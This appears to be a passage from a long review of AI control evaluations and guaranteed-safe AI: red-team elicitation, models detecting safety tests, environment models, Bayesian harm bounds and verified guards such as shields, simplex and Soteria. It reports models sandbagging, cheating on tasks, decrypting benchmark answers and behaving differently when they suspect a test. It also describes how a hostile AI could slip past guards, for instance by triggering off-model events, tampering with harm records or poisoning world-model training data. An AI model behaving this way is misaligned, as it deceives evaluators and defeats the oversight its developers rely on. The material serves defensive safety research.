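Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can give tighter bounds when engineers combine them with knowledge of how a system works. For example, if two backup components each fail independently once in 1,000 uses, both will fail together once in a million uses. A hostile AI undermines this calculation as well. If it can find a condition that disables both components, their failures are no longer independent, and they may fail together once in 1,000 uses or more often.

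### Giving the red team an advantage

But a red team doesn't have to work under the same conditions as the AI. Evaluators can tell the red team exactly how the safeguards work and let it try again after each failure, whereas a real AI might have to guess and might get only one chance. The measured rate of harm would then be higher than the real one, which makes it a conservative estimate.

This reply holds when the red team is at least as good at attacking as the AI, knows everything relevant that the AI could learn, and has every option that the AI will have in use. The team must also put in enough effort to find the attacks it is capable of finding. The evaluators can arrange most of this by handing over documents, extending deadlines and copying the real system in detail. But they can't supply ability that nobody on the team has, and extra time won't make up for its absence.

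The reply is therefore convincing for AIs that are clearly weaker than expert humans at the relevant kind of attack. For stronger AIs, the human testers' advantage in time and information has to make up for their lesser skill, and a test in which they find no successful attack can't show whether it does.

### Where the worst-case assumption is weakest

The elicitation gap is likely to widen as models become more capable than their testers. Evaluators can't measure the gap directly, but they can look for indirect signs, for instance by comparing teams of different skill. If better teams keep finding new attacks, they probably haven't found the strongest one yet. If better teams find nothing new, the gap may have closed, or all the teams may be missing the same attacks.

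Using AI as the red team would make the team more skilled but its results harder to trust. A capable model might "sandbag", which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberately underperforming to hide dangerous capabilities. A weaker model that evaluators have better reason to trust may miss attacks that the stronger one would see. Any attack an untrusted model finds is still useful because evaluators can run it and watch what happens, but its failure to find one is much weaker evidence.

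The test setting is another source of error, because a clean result in one setting doesn't limit the possible harm in another unless something links the two. Sinha and colleagues warn that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. They cite a review of red-team research in which every paper on AI red teams described an attack on an AI component, while none of the papers on traditional cybersecurity teams did. A hostile AI could attack both AI components and the rest of the system.

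Relying on safe substitutes for dangerous tasks is another weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues, who study how much AI helps people to cause harm, note that performance on a substitute does not always predict performance on the real task. They propose first checking that results carry over between similar harmless tasks. They also complain that published red-team summaries give too little detail about methods for outsiders to judge whether the setting was realistic.

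Worst-case safeguards can also create too much work for reviewers. Suppose the safeguards hold up 2% of harmless actions for human review, and the AI takes 100,000 actions a day. Reviewers then have 2,000 false alarms to deal with every day, even if the AI was never hostile. A company may respond by relaxing the safeguards or approving actions without reading them, and the evaluation's results would then no longer apply to the system in use.

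Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety studies, missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. This is a good reason to accept some loss of useful work when the harm would be catastrophic, but a weaker one when mistakes are easy to undo. A control evaluation can't determine how much usefulness to give up, because it doesn't estimate how likely the AI is to be hostile.

### Models that recognise tests

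Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, and some then behave differently. In Anthropic's 2025 alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

Training may encourage models to reason about their own situation. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in March 2026 that such reasoning had increased while OpenAI trained o3 and newer models for capability. OpenAI also measured how far a model favours its grader over another authority. It trained two copies of the model on invented documents in which the grader and the other authority preferred different ways of writing code, and swapped their preferences between the copies. A larger difference between the copies' code, in the direction their graders preferred, meant that the model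 favoured the grader more. OpenAI found that this difference grew during o3's training.

Some American and Chinese models recognise safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the lab Neo Research had found this recognition in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American ones within months.

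Counting how often a model mentions being tested can understate how often it recognises a test. A 2026 overview on the forum LessWrong, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that researchers examining the internals of Anthropic's Mythos found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour with no sign of this in its written reasoning. Meta's Muse Spark, by contrast, named Apollo and METR, another outside evaluator, in its reasoning and called some scenarios classic traps.

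Models can also behave worse in evaluations than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

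An experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fits that pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The added line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, which may be why it had an effect. peralice calls the work tentative, and this result comes from a single environment.

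Developers now treat models' recognition of tests as a routine measurement problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses it together with external validity, which is whether test results carry over to real use. Besides fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and deployment and runs adversarial audits. Real conversations can also supply more natural test material. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explore using them in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, because hand-written prompts can be narrow or easy to recognise as tests.

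Tests of intention are undermined most when a model recognises that it is being tested, because they measure what the model chooses to do. If a model declines to steal data because it suspects a trap, the evaluators learn little about what it would do elsewhere. In a control evaluation the red team chooses the harmful behaviour, so the result does not depend on whether the model would have chosen it. OpenAI similarly distinguishes testing whether a model has a capability from testing how robust a safeguard is.

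Control evaluations can still mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that attacks for the red team can hold back. It can also cheat on tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers. An AI monitor used as a safeguard may be more vigilant in a test than in ordinary use. The red team would then face a stronger defence than the one in use and would underestimate the harm.

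## Whether an environment model can be trusted

A guard with a sound proof holds against every policy the AI could follow, so it has no elicitation gap. But the proof covers only the modelled environment, and a hostile AI has the most to gain where the model differs from reality. GS AI therefore needs environment models that cover every harmful possibility and still let the AI do useful work.

### Six levels of environment model

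Dalrymple and colleagues rank environment models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The water tank, which holds 100 units and loses between 2 and 6 at each step, can illustrate every level.

| Level | Environment model | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | An AI trained on past records, with no description of how water behaves |
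| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next water level from earlier ones |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that experts wrote | An AI that proposes many sets of equations, including the textbook ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same equations after hydraulic engineers have checked every line |
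| 4 | A model formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | A minimum outflow derived from gravity, the depth of the water and the width of the pipe |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | A proof that the control program never requests an inflow above 10 |

Level 5 is the safest but the narrowest. The example is true whatever the water does, so it can't rule out an overflow. For physical harm, level 4 is usually the best available option.

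Engineers can build a level 4 or 5 model by hand when they know or control the surroundings, as they do for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for an AI that deals with human users, the world economy or a fragile ecosystem. They suggest having language models write the environment model as a readable program, which would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The main difficulty would be making accurate predictions. A single system can also mix levels, with a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

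Level 4 also has problems. Current physics is reliable only in certain domains, so the specification also has to keep the system within those domains. The computation would be immense. And even with perfect physics, we couldn't tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

### Sound overapproximation, step by step

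A sound overapproximation must include everything the real system can do. Suppose the tank's engineers want a simpler model that tracks only a rough water level.

1. They choose coarser states. Here these are bands of 10 units (0 to 10, above 10 up to 20, and so on), plus one state for an overflow.
2. They link each real state to the model state that describes it. A level of 91 belongs to the band from 90 to 100.
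3. They check that the model can copy every real step. If the real tank can go from *x* to *x′*, the model must be able to go from the band containing *x* to the band containing *x′*. With a full inflow of 10, a level between 80 and 90 rises by 4 to 8 units, so the model must allow the tank either to stay in that band or to move up one.
4. They link the steps together. Since the model can copy each step, it can copy any sequence of steps. If no sequence in the model leads to an overflow, no real sequence does either.

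The model also allows things that can't happen, such as a tank at 81 passing 90 in one step. This error is harmless because it can only make the guard more careful.

The extra care makes the guard more restrictive. In the top band, the guard can't distinguish a level of 91 from a level of 100, so it can allow an inflow of only 2. The guard that had the exact level allowed 10 at 91. If the engineers merge all the bands into one, the inflow can never exceed 2. If their model also allows for the outlet jamming, the guard can never add any water, so the tank is useless even though the model is sound.

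### Probability, nondeterminism and people

An environment model can describe an uncertain event probabilistically or nondeterministically. A probabilistic model gives the event's frequency, for example that a pedestrian at the kerb steps into the road one time in a thousand. A nondeterministic model gives only the possibilities, so the verifier has to check both the case where the pedestrian steps out and the case where they don't.

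A model with probabilities usually leaves the AI more freedom, but the probabilities have to be correct and stay correct. For example, if cars always brake for pedestrians, people may start stepping into the road more often. A nondeterministic model only lists what can happen, so it has no probabilities to get wrong. A model can also combine the two approaches by letting a probability lie anywhere in a range, as in robust control.

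Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people nondeterministically, as sets of possible behaviours, because they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

The speed that can be proved safe depends heavily on the choice of set. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from a car's path, and the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared with no delay. If the model limits people to 2 metres per second, the pedestrian needs at least a second to reach the path. A car travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) can stop in that time, so it is provably safe. If the model includes sprints at 8 metres per second, the car has only a quarter of a second to stop and must slow to 7 km/h. If the model includes people appearing in the path without warning, the car is provably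 safe only when it is stationary.

Choosing such a set is harder still for a chatbot, because someone who reads a message could do almost anything next. If the model included every possible reaction, no message would be permitted. Ruling out some reactions would require a reliable theory of what a message cannot make people do.

### The dispute over feasibility

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds argue that the claims made for GS AI go far beyond what its models can support. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper that named GS AI, replied to both in 2025.

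Dickson starts from the premise that proofs apply to symbols. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, its engineers had proved that its software was free of certain bugs, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

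Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues had written this into their definition. The disagreement is about how good the model can be.

**Complexity.** Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate a whole human body for years to prove that a piece of DNA is harmless. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Scientists could show that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because overapproximation usually rules out some safe cases.

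Omohundro has a simpler answer to the DNA example. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the synthesis machine would come with a proof that it can make only those. The proof requires a model of the machine but not of the human body.

These replies show that a guarantee does not need an exact simulation. Ammann's test is still not a complete safety model because, as Dickson had pointed out, DNA can do harm in ways other than through a virus. Omohundro's list avoids this problem by leaving the biology to the board. The proof is then feasible, but a dangerous sequence could still harm people if the board approved it.

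Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained entirely in simulation. The bat's soft rubber was the hardest thing to model, and the engineers got good results by representing it with three extra springs. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified a limit on the error of this shortcut, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be sound.

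Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate models of the world are possible, because an AI is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and an AI that can do so shows that such models can exist. But an attacker only needs to be right about one plan, while a model used to guard against it has to be accurate for every plan the attacker might try.

**Missing data.** Even perfect equations need starting data. Dickson observes that Google's scientists took years to map one millionth of a human brain, and that the result filled 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that an exact prediction needs full starting data but a bound does not. The tank example confirms this, since the proof works for any starting level up to 100. Data still affect how useful the system is in practice, because everything the modellers don't know makes the set of possibilities larger and the guard stricter.

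Hatfield-Dodds considers it laughable to claim that sound overapproximations of the real world could be tight enough to use. He also accuses advocates of GS AI of changing the subject, because they discuss closed, well-understood domains when they argue that it is feasible but general-purpose AI when they argue that it is important. Another critic asked how anyone would overapproximate human psychology.

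Ammann concedes much of this, and thinks GS AI works best where the science is solid and chaotic effects don't dominate, such as in power grids, supply chains and research processes. In Ammann's view, it is a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out in a large population. Both sides agree that it is not a promising way to build safe chatbots. Ammann's reason is that natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety.

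Ammann nevertheless recommends GS AI for systems that are so good at exploiting human psychology that people can't safely talk to them. The AI would only receive a formal problem and return a solution, with a proof that the solution is correct and unique. Its only choice would be whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information, leaving almost no room for a hidden message. For problems with several solutions, the guard could instead limit the AI's freedom to choose between them.

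This proposal needs no model of human psychology, and I see no flaw in its logic for problems with one right answer. It does not help with advice, teaching or negotiation. Critics have asked what share of economically valuable work could fit this format, and Ammann gives no estimate.

**Help from AI.** Dickson accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs, but expects little help with writing models and specifications until AI is superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help with this work soon, with human experts auditing the results, as in Dalrymple's thesis. Whether this would be enough is still an open question, because a fluent draft can leave out a harmful possibility that its human auditors also overlook.

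Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the proof applies to the machine in front of them. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, and agrees that people would have to trust the hardware. This moves the problem to the trusted computing base but doesn't solve it.

The main unsettled question is whether a model can be trusted for systems such as power grids, where the physics is well understood but people and markets also affect what happens. Hatfield-Dodds calls GS AI vaporware and asks for a demonstration. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were underway. More argument is unlikely to settle this. A convincing demonstration would need a model that experts had tried and failed to break, and a guard that still let the AI do most of its job.

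### One layer or a guarantee

Safety engineers often compare defences to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but a stack may have no hole that goes all the way through. One researcher who works on GS AI described it as a source of such slices, and added that "guaranteed safe" would then be the wrong name. Ammann presents GS AI as part of a portfolio and denies that it is a cure for every AI risk. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring a running system for surprises is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

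The joint bound resolves most of this dispute. The proof bounds the risk within the model, and monitoring reduces the harm from events outside it, so it makes sense to use both. Together they form one layer of protection with an unknown chance of failure. The name "guaranteed safe" is misleading if people take it to describe the real world.

The layer has an unusual advantage because any flaw in it must lie in the model, the specification or the trusted computing base. A red team that finds no attack can't narrow down where the remaining danger lies. However, stacking layers helps much less if they share a weakness, such as reliance on a single water-level sensor.

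### Trusting the most pessimistic plausible theory

Modellers who can't agree on one environment model could keep many and act on the most worrying one that still fits the evidence. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea to derive a bound on harm. They compare the set of models to a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One member is right, but no one knows which, and the others may outvote that member. If the committee always acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate, it can't underestimate the danger.

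Some theories are too implausible to be given this veto, so the method weighs every theory by Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a prior weight. After each observation, the method multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory had assigned to that observation, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The results are called posterior weights.

The guard ranks the theories from the highest posterior weight to the lowest. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. Call the set of theories that remain *S*. The bound is

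P(harm under the true theory) ≤ max over τ in *S* of P(harm under τ).

Suppose three theories have weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the chance that some action causes harm is 0.1% under the first, 5% under the second and 60% under the third. With α = 0.1, the guard drops the third theory because its weight is less than a tenth of the total, so the bound on the chance of harm is 5%. With α = 0.01, the guard keeps the third theory and the bound rises to 60%.

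The result's two main conditions are that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero, and that α is less than η times that weight, where η is the accepted chance that the bound will fail. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − η, for every action and at every step, even if the observations depend on one another.

The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that the chance of that theory's weight ever falling below η times its prior is at most η. If the weight never falls that low, it stays above α, so the theory is always in *S* and the maximum can't be lower than the true risk.

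The second condition makes the guard very restrictive. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million and the guard needs 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100 million. The guard can then block an action because of almost any theory that the data haven't made extremely improbable.

A less demanding version covers independent observations from a single fixed distribution. Once it has enough data, the guard can use the theory whose posterior weight multiplied by predicted harm is highest, and the true risk will be no greater than the risk under that theory. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independence unrealistic.

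The guards were tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. At the start, 1,024 theories about how the levers pay are equally likely, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, guards with very small α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, the guard rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Guards with larger α also tended to underestimate the risk of the most dangerous levers.

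Even a guard that used the true theory often failed when it allowed a 10% risk of explosion per action, which compounds to a 93% risk over 25 actions.

A hostile AI might also tamper with the record of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of actual harm with a theory of recorded harm. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so before then nobody can tell from the evidence alone which is right. A small enough α would probably keep both in *S*, and if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guard could block the first attempt at tampering.

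This approach requires only that the list of theories include the true one, rather than that a single model be sound. A longer list is more likely to include it, but also spreads the prior weight more thinly and makes the guard more cautious. Computing the weights exactly is also impractical for a rich set of theories. Bengio and colleagues would use neural networks to approximate them, and they list as an open problem how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the resulting risk estimates.

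### Attacks on learned models

Experiments on learned environment models show what can go wrong at the lower levels of the scale. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) tested whether one corrupted observation can damage a model's predictions many steps later. The main test used a small recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each step to the next. The attack made a limited change to the first observation only, in the direction that disturbed the network most. Parmar compared the resulting error with that of a network without memory, which received a fresh disturbance at the step being measured.

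At the first step, the error was 2.26 times as large in the network with memory. The ratio fell to 1.01 at the second step and 0.021 at the fifth. Parmar calls such attacks "trajectory-persistent", but these results don't meet the paper's definition, which requires a ratio far above 1 after the first step. The error mostly faded, and over 30 steps the attack changed the total reward by less than 0.2%.

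The results depended on the network's design. A version with random elements had a first-step ratio of only 0.65, though its error faded more slowly. A test version of DreamerV3, a well-known learned environment model, had a ratio of 0.026. Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a network on the worst disturbances its developers can find, reduced the main network's first-step ratio by 59.5%, to 0.92.

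Parmar's results are weak evidence about real systems in either direction. The main network started with random weights, and Parmar describes no training on an environment before the attack. The DreamerV3 test used artificial observations.

An attack on the training data can last longer because it changes the model itself. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes an attack called BadDreamer on a model that predicts traffic video. The attackers added a rider to the training scenes but left the rider out of the footage of what happened next. The model learned to omit a visible rider from its forecasts, and a driving system trained on top of it planned worse routes, though the researchers did not measure crashes.

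The survey also covers an experiment in which Lambert and colleagues altered the last layer of a model used to balance a pole on a cart. Control became much worse, but the model's predictions fitted the validation data as well as before. A guard's designers therefore can't rely on average accuracy, since a model can do well on recorded data and still be wrong about the actions that matter.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for many separate links between a model error and harm, but no attack that researchers had traced through the whole loop, from corrupted predictions to actions, new training data and further harm. They also warn against too much caution, because a system that avoids everything uncertain may never collect the data that would reduce its uncertainty.

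### Why optimisation finds the errors

Model exploitation is the tendency of planners to pick plans that their model overrates. More search makes it more likely, even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model is 99.99% accurate but wrongly gives one bad plan in 10,000 a higher score than any good plan. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost never get a bad one. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has about a 10% chance of getting one, and with 50,000 plans the chance is over 99%.

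*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. It proves that in settings with finitely many states and actions, and a rich enough set of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or scores them all the same. Restricting the AI to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this.

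Some of these reversals are tiny, so the paper also works out how far ahead an AI can plan before they can become large. Let *e* be the largest difference between the model's probabilities and the real ones for a single step, and let *g* be the largest reversal that the designer will accept, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The safe planning horizon is

*H* = ½ [(1 + *g*) + √((1 − *g*)² + 4*g*/*e*)].

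With *g* = 1 and *e* = 0.01, the horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon to only 101 steps, so long plans require extremely accurate models.

The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who treats a single learned model as the truth. It does not refute sound overapproximation, in which a verifier checks a whole set of possible behaviours. That method requires the set to include the real behaviour, but it doesn't rely on any single member of the set to rank policies correctly.

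Recent measurements show that planners exploit model errors in practice. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested 13 combinations of learned model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. With the standard planner, further planning made the model more confident but the plan worse. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) found that the remedy depends on the size of the model's errors. If the errors are small, the planner fails because it never tried the right action. If they are large, it picks the actions that the model overrates most, and a wider search makes this worse.

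An optimiser does not always exploit its model more than a simpler method would. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the rewards that several planners predicted with the rewards they received. All the planners predicted too much reward, by about 2 units at the shortest planning horizon and about 2.5 at the longest. Some optimism was expected because of the way the models estimate future reward. The paper found no evidence that its combined method, which refines plans using the model's gradients, exploited the model more than random sampling did.

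Developers can repair some errors by letting the planner fail and retraining the model on the results. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube by practising inside a learned model. The model sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed, and more search could not correct this error. After retraining on the arm's real attempts in the simulator, the success rate rose in all four tests, with the largest gain from 66.6% to 84.8%. The paper leaves open when the planner will again exploit errors in the model. The method also needs failures to learn from, which is unacceptable when a failure would be catastrophic.

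## Experiments with verified guards around untrusted AI

Engineers put verified guards around trains, robots and aircraft long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI. They couldn't prove that their most powerful controllers were safe, so they placed a small trusted component between the controller and the machine, as in the tank example. Researchers now test the same approach on language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. These experiments come closest to combining the worst-case assumption with an environment model, but few involve an AI that is trying to cause harm.

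### Shielding

A shield is a guard that engineers extract from a safety proof before the AI starts work. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with the example of a train that must stop before a certain point on the track.

1. The engineers write equations for the train's motion, including its braking rate and the longest time between two decisions.
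2. They describe a deliberately loose controller, which may brake at any time but may accelerate only if enough track would remain to stop afterwards.
3. They prove that nothing this controller could do would take the train past the stopping point.
4. While the train runs, the shield passes any action the loose controller could have taken, and replaces any other action with braking.

Suppose the train is moving at 20 metres per second, can gain or lose 1 metre per second every second, and makes one decision a second. It needs 200 metres to stop. If it accelerates for a second, it covers 20.5 metres and then needs another 220.5 to stop. The shield therefore allows acceleration only if at least 241 metres remain.

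This keeps the train safe under every policy if it starts where it can still stop, the equations hold, and the shield knows the train's true position and speed. As with the tank, that includes the policy of an AI that wants to crash the train.

A fixed shield has to allow for the weakest brakes the train might have. If the engineers know only that the brakes slow the train by at least 0.5 metres per second each second, the shield must leave 400 metres for stopping from 20 metres per second. If measurements later show a figure of at least 0.8, 250 metres is enough. Feng and colleagues built adaptive shields that relax their limits as such evidence comes in. Because the measurements are noisy, an update may be wrong, so each one uses up part of a fixed risk budget, ε. They prove that any agent behind the shield stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε. Once the budget is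 used up, the shield stops updating but keeps the limits it has already established.

An agent could spoil the statistics by picking the measurements that suit it. The design prevents this by hiding the measurements' values while the agent chooses which ones to combine, and by using each measurement only once. Feng and colleagues had learning agents in mind, but the precaution would work equally well against a hostile one.

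Feng and colleagues tested the shields in four case studies, which included trains, aircraft avoiding each other and a robot looking for a bridge in the dark. The shielded agents never crashed. Without shields, agents reached unsafe states during training, and in all but one environment they still did so afterwards. When the researchers kept the shields fixed instead of updating them, the agents learned worse policies in all four cases.

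The unshielded agents crashed because they were still learning, or had learned badly. The theorem also covers hostile policies, so within the model this hardly matters. But the theorem depends on the sensors, the code and the equations, and an agent that isn't looking for flaws in them is a weak test. The risk budget also applies to each run separately, so with a budget of one in a million per run, 10,000 training runs carry a total risk of up to 1%.

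### The simplex design

The simplex design pairs a powerful, unverified controller with a simple, verified backup. A decision module hands control to the backup while the backup can still recover. If the module waited until the next step would be unsafe, a vehicle might already have too much momentum for the backup to keep it safe.

Verifying even a backup can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for it with a design in which both controllers may be wrong. At every step:

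1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds more commands, to make a sequence that should end somewhere the system can stay safe for good, such as a car parked at the roadside.
3. The decision module checks the whole sequence against the environment model, with every disturbance the model allows.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

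The system is safe under every policy if it starts with a safe stored sequence, the decision module accepts only safe sequences, and the environment stays within the model. The proof is again by induction. The module replaces a safe sequence only with another safe one, so it always has a safe sequence to follow.

A module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved that the untrusted controller keeps full control under three conditions: its commands always leave a way to recover, the backup always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

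Ammann cites black-box simplex in reply to critics who doubt that anyone can prove an AI's behaviour safe over long periods. With this method, the AI's own plan needs checking only a step or two ahead, as long as recovery remains possible. This is a good reply for machines that can stop, but the backup sequence has to lead to lasting safety, and some systems can't simply stop and remain safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest having it circle until people can intervene. A payment that has already gone through may have no backup sequence at all.

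The hardest test of black-box simplex sent 15 simulated F-16s across a circle towards one another. The main controller flew every aircraft straight at the centre, and the backup used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. On their own, the networks let two aircraft collide. With the decision module added, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, just over the required 1,500. In a test with four aircraft, both systems were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while black-box simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended routes.

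The half-foot margin leaves almost none of the freedom that the model allows unused. A small gust missing from the model could therefore break the 1,500-foot rule, although the threshold for a near collision was only 500 feet. A designer who expected a hostile controller would want a wider margin, because such a controller could hold the system at the edge of the permitted region and wait for a gust.

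### Runtime model checking

Runtime model checking checks a running system for events that don't fit its model. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, a review of AI in cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines), use two monitors. A control monitor checks whether the proof allows the next action. A model monitor checks whether the model's equations could have produced the change in the system over each step. If a car on ice slows down less than the model requires, the model monitor reports a mismatch.

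Software called KeYmaera X translates the verified model into both checks and proves that the translation is correct. As long as the model matches the environment, the control monitor keeps every learned policy safe.

When observations don't match the model, Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm lets the agent take any action, because the proof no longer identifies a safe one. A refined version rewards the agent for bringing observations back into line with the model, and in experiments this quickly returned the agent to familiar states. Allowing any action after a mismatch is reasonable for an agent that is trying to do well, but it would be a serious mistake with a hostile AI, which could free itself from the guard by causing an off-model event.

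Against a hostile AI, the system should instead switch to a fallback when it detects a mismatch between the model and reality, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' design for a car. The combined system is safe for every policy only if the fallback works under weaker assumptions than the original proof requires and the step that revealed the mismatch hasn't already caused the harm. Fulton and Platzer note that guarantees outside the model require some limit on how far reality departs from it.

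In their version of runtime model falsification, the system allows only actions that are safe under all the models it has not yet discarded. A single remaining model can therefore rule out an action, whereas Bengio and colleagues' guard ignores theories with very low weights. The system is safe under any policy as long as one of its models is right, but if it has many models, it may allow few actions.

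### Guards for language-model agents

A train's shield needs equations of motion, but for a language-model agent that handles airline bookings, the environment model can be a set of contracts for its tools. Each contract states what must be true before the agent calls the tool and what will be true afterwards, so a guard can check every call. Even early tests gave little reason to expect models to become safer by themselves. *SafeAgentBench* (2024), which tested planning in simulated homes and similar settings, found that better language models planned better but were hardly more aware of danger.

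*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's work before and during a task. A language model drafts the tool contracts and turns a company's written policies into formal rules, which people then correct. One rule lets the agent cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer hasn't already flown part of it.

For each request, the agent writes a plan, and an automated verifier called Dafny checks that every path through it follows the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked within the last 24 hours and cancels the reservation. Dafny rejects this plan because the plan never checks whether any flights have already been flown, so the agent has to repair it. While the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then look at the plan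 for another way forward.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. They compared it with an unguarded agent, a guard that used a second language model as a judge, and two monitors that enforced rules without a verified plan. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule, first for the best of these alternatives and then for Soteria.

| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Files and documents (43 tasks) |
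|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 → 60 | 20 → 35 | 2 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 → 62 | 39 → 46 | 2 → 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 → 70 | 32 → 56 | 5 → 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 → 88 | 47 → 90 | 12 → 19 |

Soteria's agents broke no rules, while every alternative led to at least five violations in every test. The guard reduced performance on the file tasks. If rule-breaking is ignored, Opus's completion rate fell from 30% to 19%, and Haiku's from 16% to 9%. Soteria also made airline and retail tasks more expensive, because the agent wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents instead of 32. The file tasks needed only one plan each, and Soteria cut Opus's cost on them by more than half.

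The monitor blocks violations of the same rules that the score counts, so the zero is not very surprising. It shows that the monitor works, and the success rates show that the agent remains useful. But it doesn't show that the rules prevent every harm, because they cover sequences of tool calls. An agent that misled a customer in conversation could still have zero violations.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, there were 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 with a verified plan, and 12 after adding a library of ready-made, verified procedures. Only adding the monitor brought the number to zero. Because the agent can ignore its plan, the guarantee needs the monitor to hold for every policy. It also requires that the rules are right, the tools behave as their contracts state, and the agent has no other way to act. If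 a tool's result contradicts its contract, Soteria aborts the task, much as a model monitor would, but by then the tool has already acted.

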